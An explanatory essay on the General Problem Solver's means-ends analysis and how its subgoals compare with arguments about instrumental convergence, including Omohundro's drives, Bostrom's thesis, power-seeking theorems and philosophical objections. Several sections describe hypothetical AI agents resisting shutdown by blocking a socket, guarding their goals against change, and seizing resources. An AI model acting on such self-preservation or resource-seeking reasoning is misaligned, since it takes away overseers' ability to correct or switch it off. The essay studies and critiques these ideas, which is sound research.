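# Means-ends analysis in the General Problem Solver and the idea of instrumental subgoals

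## What was the General Problem Solver, and how did it turn a goal into subgoals?

The General Problem Solver (GPS) was an early artificial-intelligence program. Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw, at the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica, California, and Herbert Simon, at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, developed its first version in 1957. Its main method was means-ends analysis. The program found a difference between the present state and the goal, chose an action that reduces such a difference, and treated whatever blocked that action as a new problem. Solving the new problem is a subgoal, and the goal it serves is its supergoal. About fifty years later Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, writing about the risks of advanced AI, argued that some subgoals serve almost any goal. GPS also generated goals that nobody gave it, though in a much more modest way, and its developers documented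 the process step by step.

Newell, Shaw and Simon explained the method with a parent's errand. The example is on page 12 of the July 1959 issue of *Computers and Automation*, which printed the report on GPS they gave at a conference in Paris. A parent wants to take a son to nursery school. The difference between the present situation and the wanted one is distance, and a car changes distance. But the car won't work without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the people there don't know that the parent needs one. The difficulty is now one of communication, which a telephone can solve.

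By this point the parent is looking for a telephone, and has no interest in telephones. The call matters because of the battery, the battery because of the car, and the car because of the school. If a neighbour offered a lift, the whole chain would fall away. (GPS never ran this errand. Its authors wrote only of "some hope" that the program might manage everyday thinking of this kind.)

GPS grew out of the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in the logic of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. The Logic Theorist worked well, but its designers had taken its rules of thumb largely from introspection, and most of those rules made sense only for logic. For GPS, they asked college sophomores to solve logic problems while "thinking aloud", and built the program to reproduce what the students said and wrote as closely as they could.

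GPS was meant to solve problems, and to solve them the way people do. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) set a demanding standard for the second aim. A theory of problem solving should predict how a solver performs on particular tasks, explain which processes produce that performance, and even predict the incidental phenomena that accompany problem solving.

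Newell and Simon's thirty-page *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958) is dated 30 December 1958, half a year before the Paris conference. Newell (1963) recounts in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* that the first version ran on JOHNNIAC, a computer with 4,096 words of storage, and soon outgrew it. The team rewrote GPS for IBM machines with about eight times as much storage, and the rewrite had gone through four versions by early 1963. Newell acknowledged that the word "general" in the program's name was partly an aspiration.

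### Objects, operators and differences

GPS could work on a problem once someone had expressed it as objects and operators. An object is a thing or a state of affairs, such as a position in chess, a mathematical expression or the contents of a computer's memory. An operator is an action or rule that changes one object into another, such as sawing logs into boards. Many operators have preconditions, which must be true before the operator can be applied. In chess, not every move is legal in every position.

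A difference is a feature in which the current object doesn't match the desired one. For logic, the team defined six kinds. One expression might have a letter that the other lacks, or contain the same letter a different number of times. A part might have the wrong sign (negated or not), the wrong connective (an "and" where the target has an "or"), the wrong grouping or the wrong order.

The table of connections is a grid with differences down the side and operators along the top. A mark in a cell means that the operator affects that difference. For example, a mark in the "distance" row under "car" means that a car affects distance. GPS's authors supplied the table for logic, though they remarked that a program could easily work it out by comparing the two sides of each rule. If a rule takes "A or B" and returns "B or A", it evidently affects order.

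### Three kinds of goal

GPS had three main kinds of goal, each with its own method.

- *Transform object A into object B.* GPS compares the two. If they are identical, it has finished. Otherwise it takes the most important difference and sets up the goal of reducing it. Success produces a new object, C, and GPS then sets up the goal of transforming C into B.
- *Reduce difference D between A and B.* GPS looks for an operator relevant to D and sets up the goal of applying that operator to A. If this fails, it tries the next relevant operator.
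- *Apply operator Q to object A.* GPS compares A with the form that Q requires. If A fits, GPS applies the operator and gets a new object. If A doesn't fit, GPS sets up the goal of transforming A into the required form.

The last of these makes the process recursive. An unmet precondition becomes a "transform" goal, the kind of goal GPS began with, and GPS applies the same three methods to it. The result is a tree with the original problem at the top and, below each goal, the subgoals GPS set up to achieve it. In Newell's description, the program is always at one node of this tree and moves up to a supergoal or down to a new subgoal depending on how the current attempt turns out.

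Newell, Shaw and Simon called the underlying idea the principle of subgoal reduction, which is to make progress by replacing a goal with a set of easier ones. They didn't think it was self-evident, and pointed out that no chess or checkers program of the time made essential use of it.

A short run from the Paris report shows the methods calling one another. GPS has to turn R·(~P ⊃ Q) into (Q ∨ P)·R, where a dot means "and", ∨ means "or", ⊃ means "if … then" and ~ means "not". It compares the two expressions and finds R on the left in the first and on the right in the second, a difference of order. For this difference the table lists rule 1, which swaps the two sides of an "and" or an "or". The expression fits the rule, so GPS applies it and gets (~P ⊃ Q)·R.

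Next, GPS compares this new expression with the target and finds that the connective inside the bracket is ⊃ where the target has ∨. The first relevant operator is rule 5, which rewrites an "or" as a negated "and". But rule 5 must start from an "or", which is what GPS is trying to obtain, so it drops the attempt and applies rule 6, which turns A ⊃ B into ~A ∨ B. Since two negations cancel, the result is (P ∨ Q)·R. One more swap produces the target. The whole run takes 16 goals.

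### Which subgoals GPS refused

GPS dropped rule 5 because it evaluated each goal before working on it. It checked whether the goal was worth achieving and likely to succeed, and could reject it at that point. Without this step, GPS could have gone on for ever, looking for an "or" in order to get an "or".

The most important test used a ranking of the differences by difficulty, which GPS was given along with the table. For logic, the differences from hardest to easiest were a missing letter, a superfluous letter, a wrong number of occurrences, a wrong sign, a wrong connective, a wrong grouping and a wrong order. A difference in part of an expression ranked below a difference in the whole. GPS worked on the hard differences first. It would accept a new, easier difference in order to remove a hard one, but it would not accept a harder difference in order to remove an easier one. In the run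 above, it rejected the subgoal under rule 5 because the new difference was "no easier" than the one it already had.

Other checks were narrower. In trigonometry, GPS used an identity such as tan x = sin x / cos x only if the functions the identity would introduce already occurred in the expression.

The authors stressed that all of this is heuristic, meaning that it often helps but does not guarantee success. They also warned that their printed examples kept to the correct path and so understated the amount of trial and error involved.

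### A run that ended in failure

Newell and Simon's *GPS, a Program That Simulates Human Thought* includes a run that went wrong. Bitsavers, an online archive of old computing documents, lists the paper among the RAND papers for April 1961. In the run, GPS starts from (R ⊃ ~P)·(~R ⊃ Q) and has to reach ~(~Q·P).

The target contains no R, so GPS sets up the goal of removing R. It first tries rule 8, which keeps one half of an "and" and discards the other. Keeping the left half leaves R ⊃ ~P, which lacks Q. GPS ranks a missing letter as harder to fix than an extra one, so it rejects the subgoal of putting Q back. Keeping the right half loses P, and GPS rejects the subgoal of restoring it too.

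It turns to rule 7, which takes an expression of the form (A ∨ B)·(A ∨ C) and merges the two A's, giving A ∨ (B·C). This would at least leave one R in place of two. But rule 7 requires an "or" in each bracket, and the expression has ⊃ in both. So "change the connective" becomes a subgoal, and rule 6 achieves it, first on the left and then on the right:

(~R ∨ ~P)·(R ∨ Q)

Rule 7 still doesn't fit, because the term it merges must be the same in both brackets, and here one has ~R and the other has R. GPS sets up a subgoal to change the sign of the second R. Applying Rule 6 in reverse does that, but it also brings back the ⊃ that GPS had just removed. (Subgoals that undo one another were a lasting weakness of the method.) The next subgoal would be to change that connective again. GPS rejects it, finds nothing else to try, and stops after 19 goals.

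The subgoal of changing the connective, like the one about the car battery, comes from what an operator requires. The target, ~(~Q·P), contains no "or". GPS tries to produce one only because rule 7 requires it, and it considers rule 7 only because of the R. Without rule 7 in its list of operators, GPS would not have this reason to change the connective.

GPS did solve the problem, using a second method called planning. The Paris report presents planning as an antidote to "seeing only one step ahead" in means-ends analysis. GPS strips the problem down to its letters, solves this simpler version, and uses the solution as a plan for the real one. Here the simpler problem is to get from (PR)(QR) to (PQ). The first plan failed. The second was to apply rule 8 to get the left half, apply rule 8 to the original again to get the right half, and then join the two with rule 12, which combines "if A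 then B" and "if B then C" into "if A then C". This plan worked, with some rewriting along the way, and the whole solution took 25 goals.

That solution begins with rule 8, which GPS had rejected in the failed run. Losing Q does no harm, because GPS can go back to the original expression for the other half. The difficulty rule prevents endless regress in the easy problem, but it blocks the solution here because it compares one object at a time with the target and doesn't account for two incomplete pieces that will fit together later.

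### The student who thought aloud

Newell and Simon cared about the failed run because a student had failed in much the same way. They compared the program's 19-goal trace with the transcript of that student, who had talked throughout while working on the same problem and told the experimenter which rules to apply.

GPS and the student agree closely for most of the way. The student also thought of rule 8 first, and also dropped it after seeing that it would remove a letter the target needs. The student then aimed for rule 7, saw that the ⊃ signs stood in the way, used rule 6 to remove them, ran into the mismatched sign on R, and got stuck. By the standard the team had set in 1958, this is good evidence. Predicting a person's false start with rule 8, and the reason for abandoning it, is more telling than solving a logic problem, which many programs might do.

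Newell and Simon counted five exceptions. The two records show some of the differences. The student asked for rule 6 on both brackets at once, while GPS dealt with one bracket and then the other. After reaching the mismatched sign, the student decided that using rule 6 on the right-hand bracket had been a mistake. GPS did not go back to that step. It reached the same expression by applying rule 6 again, as a new step towards changing the sign.

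Newell and Simon were cautious about how much this proved, because they had only one subject and a program with many adjustable parts. Another reason for caution is that they had built GPS to match what students did on problems like this one. A good fit therefore shows that means-ends analysis can produce this stretch of behaviour in detail, which nobody could take for granted in 1961. It is weaker evidence that people in general think this way.

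### What else GPS worked on, and what people had to supply

GPS's claim to generality rested on keeping the three kinds of goal and their methods the same from task to task, and putting everything about a particular subject into a separate part that Newell called the task environment. GPS used 33 goals to prove the trigonometric identity (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x = 1. By 1963 it also had a task environment for missionaries and cannibals, a puzzle about ferrying two groups across a river in a small boat without letting the cannibals outnumber the missionaries.

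The longest list of tasks is in Ernst and Newell's *GPS* (1969), a book that revises thesis work of 1966 at Carnegie. It takes a later version of the program through eleven tasks:

- missionaries and cannibals
- symbolic integration
- the Tower of Hanoi
- proving theorems in the predicate calculus
- a river crossing for a father and two sons
- a monkey that has to reach some bananas
- a puzzle with three coins
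- parsing sentences
- the bridges of Königsberg
- measuring out water with two jugs
- continuing a series of letters

GPS solved all of them except the Königsberg puzzle, which asks for a walk that crosses each of the city's seven bridges exactly once. Euler had proved in the eighteenth century that no such walk exists, so GPS could only search and then stop without a solution.

This is an impressive spread for one program in the 1960s, though most of the items are small puzzles, and people did a good deal of the work before GPS started. For each task someone had to supply:

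- a way of writing down the objects
- the operators and their preconditions
- a routine for detecting differences
- the connections between differences and operators
- the ranking of the differences by difficulty

The ranking of differences could change with the subject. In trigonometry, a wrong connective counted as more serious than a wrong number of occurrences, the reverse of the order for logic. The missionaries and cannibals puzzle needed extra routines because the boat trips did not fit the format used for rules of logic, and because the program had to check that each new arrangement of people was allowed. Newell reports that the general core took about 4,700 words of computer memory, logic 2,100 and the missionaries and cannibals puzzle 900. The guide's instructions for adding a new task have about twenty headings.

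How to write a task down so that GPS could work on it became a research subject of its own, which Ernst and Newell (1967) took up in *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*. Newell, Shaw and Simon had seen from the start that the program had too little knowledge. They wrote in the Paris report that it would have to learn tricks special to each subject, such as reducing everything in trigonometry to sines and cosines. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell spent much of the next thirty years on the limitations and inflexibility of these first programs, and in his last decade worked mainly on a successor system called Soar.

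## Why would agents with different goals share the same subgoals?

GPS looked for an "or" because one of its rules required one. On another task, with other rules, it would have looked for something else. In the 2000s, a few writers argued that sufficiently capable AI systems would share some subgoals whatever their tasks. Two of these, staying switched on and gathering resources, could bring such systems into conflict with people.

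### Omohundro's drives

The best-known early statement is a short paper that Steve Omohundro posted online in November 2007 and published in a conference volume the next year. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, predicts that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to:

- model their own operation and improve themselves
- clarify their goals and write them down as a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better
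- act as a rational economic agent would
- protect the utility function from changes, and whatever measures utility from corruption
- protect themselves from harm
- acquire resources and use them efficiently

By a "drive" he means a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute talk on the paper, summarises the derivation, starting with a theorem from economics. An agent either behaves as if it maximised expected utility, or it can be exploited into losing resources and getting nothing it values in return. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay for ticket after ticket and end up no better off. Competitors exploit only the weaknesses they find. Omohundro argues that a system that can inspect and rewrite itself would look for all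 of its weaknesses, provided the search didn't use too many resources, and so would move towards maximising expected utility.

The expected utility of an action *a* is the utility of each outcome *o*, weighted by how probable the action makes it:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Most of the other drives follow from this formula and some facts about the world. Omohundro's example is a robot whose utility depends only on winning chess games. Suppose it expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running, but someone is walking over to unplug it, and it estimates a 50% chance that they will succeed. Continuing to play has an expected utility of 500. If blocking the socket is certain to work but means winning ten fewer games, it has an expected utility of 990. So the robot blocks the socket, although its utility function contains no term for survival.

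The same reasoning applies to resources, since money buys chess books and tutors, and more computing power improves play. The robot also has reason to protect its utility function. If someone altered it to value checkers as well, it would play less chess, which is a loss by its present standard. Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent might have an unusual utility function that refers to its own stored value, or it might delete parts it never expects to use to save space. It might also adopt a taste for revenge to deter attackers, a case he credits to Carl Shulman.

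A later version, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), calls the drives "instrumental subgoals", which is close to the language of GPS.

The first step of the derivation is the weakest. *AI prediction case study 5*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the theorem shows what happens to agents that don't maximise expected utility, but doesn't directly imply that an AI will be driven to start maximising it. Omohundro has to answer that self-improvement would drive the AI to do so, which is plausible only where the losses are large enough to be worth preventing. But the chess robot would have a reason to block the socket even if it weren't perfectly rational, as long as it preferred more wins to fewer and could foresee what unplugging would do.

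### Bostrom's thesis

The usual name for this idea, instrumental convergence, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He distinguished final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states the thesis that achieving several instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

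He discusses five categories, and he qualifies every one of them.

- *Self-preservation.* An agent with a goal that extends into the future can usually do more for it by still being there. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy.
- *Goal-content integrity.* An agent is more likely to serve its present final goals later if it still has them later. This applies to final goals only, and a competent agent changes its subgoals all the time. It may even change a final goal, for instance to make its promises credible to others.
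- *Cognitive enhancement.* Better reasoning and more information tend to produce better decisions. They also cost something, and an agent with good advisers may not need them. (Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, which digests part of its own brain once it has found a rock to settle on.)
- *Technological perfection.* Better technology yields more of what an agent values from the same inputs, but the agent must set this against the cost of developing and learning to use it.
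- *Resource acquisition.* Matter, energy and time can serve almost any goal. An agent without the technology to use them, or with strong competitors, may find that getting more isn't worth the expense.

A modest goal doesn't necessarily limit how many resources an agent will seek. Bostrom imagines an agent that maximises expected utility and wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop unless checking has a downside or it has something better to do.

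Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. Most people file their tax returns, and doing so prevents trouble that would get in the way of nearly anything else they want, but they wouldn't say they have a drive to do it.

*Instrumental convergence*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains topics in AI and mathematics, makes a similar point about air travel. Everyone on a plane has a ticket, but that doesn't mean passengers enjoy buying tickets. The article adds that a means has to be better than the alternatives, not just better than nothing. A $20,000 ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but it fails this test if a $400 ticket would too. "Acquire resources" is broad enough to pass for most goals, but "acquire resources by mining with pickaxes" probably isn't.

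### Did the idea come from GPS?

Some of the same words turn up in the papers on GPS and in the convergence argument. The citations, though, lead somewhere else.

In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) expects AI systems to converge on a design that he traces to John von Neumann's work on microeconomics. Bostrom calls Omohundro's two papers "pioneering", and his reference list has nothing by Newell, Shaw or Simon. He did know of GPS. His later book on superintelligence describes it in one sentence of the history chapter as a program that could in principle solve many formally specified problems, but that sentence doesn't connect it with instrumental goals.

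The shared vocabulary is weak evidence of a link to GPS. Bostrom explains intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and "means-ends reasoning", but philosophers discussed means and ends for centuries before there were computers. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length plan for benevolent AI, is a closer match because it uses "supergoal" and "subgoal" throughout. It illustrates them with a chain about driving to work, in which losing the car keys forces a change of plan, much as the flat battery does in the nursery-school errand. But its reference list doesn't include Newell, Shaw or Simon either, and it uses "supergoal" differently. In GPS, a supergoal may itself be a subgoal of a higher goal. Yudkowsky calls such a goal a "parent goal" and uses "supergoal" for goals that are valuable in themselves, like Bostrom's final goals.

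Yudkowsky's book also has a section on "convergent subgoals", written about six years before Omohundro's paper. He wrote that certain subgoals will appear under many different supergoals even if nobody designs them in, and that the most obvious is becoming more effective. He was less alarmed by this than later writers. He argued that a typical agent wants the future to contain something effective that shares its goals, and that a newcomer from another star with the same goals would serve as well as the agent itself. An agent whose goal can be achieved once and never undone has no use for its own existence afterwards. He concluded that convergent subgoals were "not a killer problem" for friendly AI.

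Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, comes closest to personally linking GPS with the idea of instrumental subgoals. In his 1982 magazine essay *Why People Think Computers Can't*, he called GPS a landmark because it showed how to write a program for a problem that the programmer can't solve. He also argued that solving any hard problem means breaking it into others, so a reasonably intelligent machine must be able to invent problems of its own. In an epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, Minsky (1984) warned against goal-achieving programs built to make themselves more and more powerful. He thought a slight accident of careless design could lead them to put their goals ahead of ours.

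Others also credit Minsky with the standard example of the danger. Someone asks an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, and the AI turns the Earth, or in some versions the whole solar system, into computers to work on it. (The hypothesis was still open at the time. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain proof-checking software, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).) Yudkowsky, who recalled first hearing the example from Minsky, diagnosed the mistake as someone taking a subgoal of their own and making it the machine's supergoal. The machine never receives people's further reasons for wanting a proof, which would have given it grounds to leave the solar system alone.

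An example about resources is the only thing recorded as passing from Minsky, who wrote about GPS, to one of the early writers on convergence. Nobody has produced evidence that Minsky got the example from GPS, or that Omohundro and Bostrom got their argument from GPS. Their argument resembles GPS, but its documented source is economics.

### Taking from a region that doesn't matter

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), the mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares turned the resource argument into theorems. They divide the universe into regions, each with its own state. The agent can act in every region, and some of its actions use or produce resources that it can spend elsewhere. Its total utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions' final states. The agent is "indifferent" to a region if that region's state does not affect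 this sum.

The second theorem gives conditions under which an agent will take resources from a region it doesn't care about. Suppose the agent can take them without using up anything it needs for its plans elsewhere, and can reach a better outcome with them than without them. Then every optimal strategy involves taking resources from the region. The third theorem extends this to an agent that cares about the region a little, as long as it gains more elsewhere than the most it could lose in the region.

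"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" illustrates this with a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, destroying it to get one unit of energy, and can use one unit to flip a bit from 0 to 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose there are two regions of two bits each. The agent cares about the first, which starts as 00, and is indifferent to the second, which starts as 01. If it leaves the second region alone, the best it can do is burn one of its own 0s to flip the other, for a score of 1. If it burns both bits in the second region, it can flip both of its own and score 2. Burning both would still be the best choice even if each 1 in the second region were worth a tenth of a point.

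Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful AI would not ignore people just because space has plenty of energy, since more energy elsewhere is no reason to leave some here. The Earth would be safe on those grounds only if taking its resources used up more than it gained, which they think unlikely on a planet that receives around ten million joules of sunlight per square metre per day. They make a similar point about whether AI systems would trade with people, since an agent in their model trades only as long as trade yields more than force.

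The paper acknowledges that the argument takes little mathematics and that readers who already find Omohundro's claims obvious will find the theorems trivial. The results depend mostly on the assumptions. The agent is assumed to find the best strategy that exists, so it is close to all-knowing. It also stands outside the universe it acts on, which makes the model awkward for studying self-preservation.

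### Keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) examines what is optimal for most goals, a question this model handles badly. It considers environments where an agent moves from state to state and collects reward.

In a simple example, an agent can end up in any of four final states. One is being switched off, and the agent can reach the other three only by staying on. Each state is equally likely to be the one its goal favours most. In one case out of four, the agent wants shutdown most and goes there directly. In the other three, it avoids shutdown, each time to reach a different state. With a thousand final states, only one of which is shutdown, it would avoid shutdown in 999 cases out of 1,000.

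The proof takes any goal that ranks shutdown first and exchanges the value of shutdown with that of one of the other three states, which produces a goal that favours staying on. Each goal that ranks shutdown first therefore has three such counterparts. Turner and colleagues generalised this to a broad class of environments with the right symmetries, and found that for most reward functions optimal behaviour keeps more options available. They call this seeking power, where "power" means the ability to achieve a range of goals.

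Most people would not call a machine power-seeking just because it avoided ending up in one state out of four. The theorem also concerns optimal behaviour, and trained AI systems may be far from optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, partly removed this second limitation by showing that similar tendencies hold for many non-optimal ways of making decisions, provided that a change of goal can redirect them towards different outcomes.

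### Objections from philosophers

Some critics doubt that the argument applies to real programs. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of chess positions it searches. However much computing power the program gets, it can't decide to break into other machines, because no such move exists for it. The objection is right about chess programs but doesn't apply to Omohundro's robot, since he defined his subject as systems that pursue goals by acting in the world. It does show that convergence depends on the range of actions available to a system as well as on its intelligence.

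In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow accepts the kind of agent Bostrom had in mind and asks what follows if its desires are random. He finds that the agent would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concludes that convergence at best weakly supports the prediction of catastrophe.

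A defender of Bostrom can question Gallow's use of random desires, because desires drawn from every conceivable ranking of outcomes are mostly chaotic, and nobody builds machines to have them. Arbital's semi-formal definition instead draws goals from short computer programs, and counts a strategy as convergent if it looks best for at least 90% of them. Acquiring resources probably serves goals of this kind, such as making a lot of something, much more often than it serves random desires. But Arbital's definition relies on a judgement about which strategy looks best, not a proof, so Gallow's result still shifts some of the burden onto those who claim convergence. Gallow's third bias also favours acquiring resources wherever having more of them means having more choices.

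*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes the bias towards preserving desires. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal never neglects the means to a goal it has, because it can pursue the goal properly before the change and no longer has it afterwards. The natural reply is that the agent chooses whether to allow the change while it still has the old goal. If the chess robot compares futures by the number of chess games won in them, it will give a low rank to a future in which it loses interest in chess. The timing argument looks stronger for agents that don't evaluate their options this way, and many may not.

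In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*, David Thorstad (2024) raises five challenges to the leading results and disputes the step from the theorems to a forecast. He also objects more broadly that a tendency to seek some power is far from a tendency to seek so much that humanity loses control. The four-state example supports this objection, since the agent there can avoid shutdown without harming anyone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach a more drastic conclusion, but only by assuming an agent that can take a region's resources without a net loss. Arbital's earlier article grants part of Thorstad's point, explaining that convergence is a claim about the space of possible agents and does not predict what any particular laboratory will build.

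In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal but doubts that it predicts much in ordinary cases. Often we can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's goals. A fortune and a seat in parliament are both forms of power, and which is greater depends on what the agent wants to do with it. This is less of a problem for an agent with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power, because that would serve almost any goal. On Tarsney's account, the argument is most informative about the very capable agents that worried Omohundro and Bostrom, and much less informative about weaker ones.

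## What does the General Problem Solver lack that the convergence argument needs?

GPS was far weaker than any agent Omohundro or Bostrom had in mind, but part of their argument already applies to it. An invented example shows which part. (Nobody has built the robot in it, and it doesn't come from the literature.)

The robot runs a program that works like GPS, and its owner gives it one of three errands.

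| Errand | Needs a charged battery | Needs coins |
|---|---|---|
| Water the plants | yes | no |
| Buy milk | yes | 3 |
| Post a parcel | yes | 3 |

It also has operators for charging its battery and for earning a coin. When the main battery is flat, a small reserve keeps the computer running and gets the robot to its charger.

### A flat battery

Suppose the robot's battery is flat and its errand is to water the plants. The program finds that the plants are dry, picks the watering operator, and sets up the subgoal of charging the battery because the operator requires it. It sets up the same subgoal if the errand involves the milk or the parcel. If the robot has no coins, earning some becomes a subgoal for two of the three errands.

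By Bostrom's definition, charging is a convergent instrumental goal here, on a tiny scale. The program arrives at it without a utility function, probabilities or a model of the future. It needs only a set of operators that share a requirement. Whoever wrote the table put that requirement there, but shared requirements are also common in the real world, since nearly every machine needs energy.

The program works on one errand at a time, so it wouldn't detect that charging helps with all three. Only someone comparing the three goal trees would see that.

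### A full battery and someone at the plug

Now the battery is full, and a person is walking over to disconnect both it and the reserve. The program checks what watering requires, finds the battery charged, and proceeds to water the plants. It doesn't set up a subgoal of keeping the battery connected, because it has found no difference for that subgoal to reduce. The Paris report in *Computers and Automation* defines a problem as wanting some outcome that one doesn't immediately know how to attain. The robot already has a charged battery, so by this definition it has no problem with its battery.

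Once the person has disconnected the battery, there is a difference between the current state and the goal state. Reconnecting the battery would then be a good subgoal, but the program can't set it because it is no longer running.

Charging a flat battery is an achievement goal because it brings about something that isn't yet true, while keeping the battery connected is a maintenance goal because it preserves something that already is. A machine can do some maintenance without looking ahead, by checking often and fixing any problems it finds. The encyclopedia entry *Newell, Allen* describes the mechanical turtles that William Grey Walter built in 1949, which plugged themselves into electrical outlets when their batteries ran low. A version of them crawled around the offices of RAND, where Newell worked. A program like GPS could do the same if someone gave it the goal of a charged battery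 every few minutes. This works when the battery drains slowly, but not when damage stops the machine from making repairs.

To deal with the person at the plug, the robot needs to predict that in a minute it will be off and the plants will still be dry. It could then find the difference between that predicted state and the wanted one. Ordinary means-ends analysis could choose an operator that would reduce the difference, such as "stand in front of the socket". So a robot that can predict well enough may resist being unplugged without maximising anything.

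GPS couldn't make this kind of prediction. The objects it worked on changed only when GPS applied an operator to them, which suits logic but not a house with other people in it. Newell did leave room for outside events in the 1963 version. A part called the Experimenter, which handled input and output, was also supposed to supply any "external environment", such as the moves of an opponent. But the Experimenter was separate from the problem solver, and that version could handle only logic and the missionaries puzzle, neither of which has an opponent.

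The prediction also has to include the robot. To connect the plug to the plants, the program must represent that the robot doing the watering runs on a battery. The invented robot's table includes this, but GPS had nothing like it. GPS needed a working computer to prove anything, but no rule of logic has a working computer as a precondition.

Storage is a better example, because GPS ran short of it. Newell's guide puts each goal at 100 to 150 words of computer memory and the working space at about 16,000 words. That space could hold at most 160 goals, even with nothing else in it, although GPS could move some goals to auxiliary storage. More memory would have helped GPS with every task. Its developers could see this, but GPS could not have made "get more memory" a subgoal, because its own memory was not among the objects it could compare or change.

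### Five coins, or ten

Suppose the battery is safe, the robot has 5 coins, and milk costs 3. The program checks for 3 coins, finds them and buys the milk. It doesn't try to earn a sixth coin, because a sixth coin wouldn't remove any difference between its current state and its goal.

Now suppose the price is unknown and equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. The shop is about to close, so there is time for only one attempt. A different agent, one that maximises its chance of getting the milk, would reason from this formula, where *n* is the number of coins it takes along:

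P(success) = *n*/10, for *n* up to 10

With 5 coins, the agent succeeds half the time. Each additional coin raises its chance of success by 10 percentage points. Ten coins make success certain, so more would not help. If earning coins is free, the agent earns five more before it sets out.

A maximiser stops sooner if earning coins is risky. If each coin after the fifth brings a 12% risk of missing closing time, the chance of success is *n*/10 × 0.88^(*n* − 5). This is highest at eight coins, at just under 55%, and a ninth coin would lower it slightly. A maximiser therefore doesn't necessarily pursue unlimited coins, but it does pursue another whenever that would improve its overall chance of success. Bostrom attached this qualification to resource acquisition.

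Simon used the word "satisfice" for setting a standard and stopping at the first option that meets it, rather than looking for the best one. He thought that people and firms mostly choose this way because they lack the time and information to find the best option. *Organizations* (1958), by James March and Simon, compares satisficing to searching a haystack for a needle sharp enough to sew with, rather than for the sharpest needle in it. GPS satisfices, because it stops at the first solution it finds, even if there is a shorter one.

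A satisficer may still seek a lot of resources, depending on what its standard measures. If the standard is "have 3 coins", the robot stops at three. If it is "have at least a 90% chance of getting the milk", the robot needs nine coins, and if it is certainty, the robot needs ten, just like the maximiser. GPS avoided the endless checking of Bostrom's paperclip agent partly because it stopped when a test was passed, and partly because it tested the current object and never its own chance of success.

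The Paris report does mention something close to a general-purpose resource. Its conclusion says that features of an object often matter more than differences between objects, and gives control of the centre in chess as an example. Checkmate doesn't require control of the centre, but players want it because it helps with most plans they might later make. The report says GPS needed a new kind of goal to handle such features, and lists this among additions that the team had investigated "to varying degrees".

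Unlike Omohundro's agents, GPS also had a rule against taking on a harder difference to remove an easier one. This rule seems to imply that GPS would reject a subgoal larger than the task it served, though this is an inference that the GPS papers don't discuss. A robot with this rule would not take over a power station to water some plants, as long as it ranked getting the power station as harder than watering the plants.

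That condition depends on a ranking of differences that people wrote, and the ranking measured difficulty, not harm. In Minsky's example, someone who gave the program the Riemann hypothesis could reasonably have ranked the missing proof as the hardest difference. The rule would then have allowed the subgoal of turning the solar system into computers, because that would count as easier.

### Planners that kept track of what they undid

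Planning programs after GPS supplied some of the missing pieces. STRIPS, which the Stanford Research Institute developed around 1970, also used means-ends analysis as its central search method (Sacerdoti's survey *Automatic Problem Solving*, winter 1980–81). It described a situation as a collection of facts and specified, for each operator, which facts it required, which it made true and which it made false.

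*The general problem solver (GPS)*, a programmer's notes on a later textbook version of the program, puts the nursery-school errand into this format. Driving the son to school requires that he is at home and the car works. Driving him there makes "son at school" true and "son at home" false.

The list of facts that an action makes untrue lets a planner track what the action uses up. Suppose the robot has 5 coins and has to buy milk and post a parcel, each of which costs 3 coins. It can afford either errand, but doing one leaves it with 2 coins, one too few for the other. A planner that records the spending will find the shortage and make a subgoal of earning one more coin.

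A planner can also undo a goal it has already achieved, a problem known in the notes as the "clobbered sibling goal". If the task is to have money and to get the son to school, a simple version of the program marks the money goal as achieved, spends the money on getting the car fixed, and then reports success. Checking at the end that all the goals still hold, the suggested remedy, catches the mistake but doesn't repair it.

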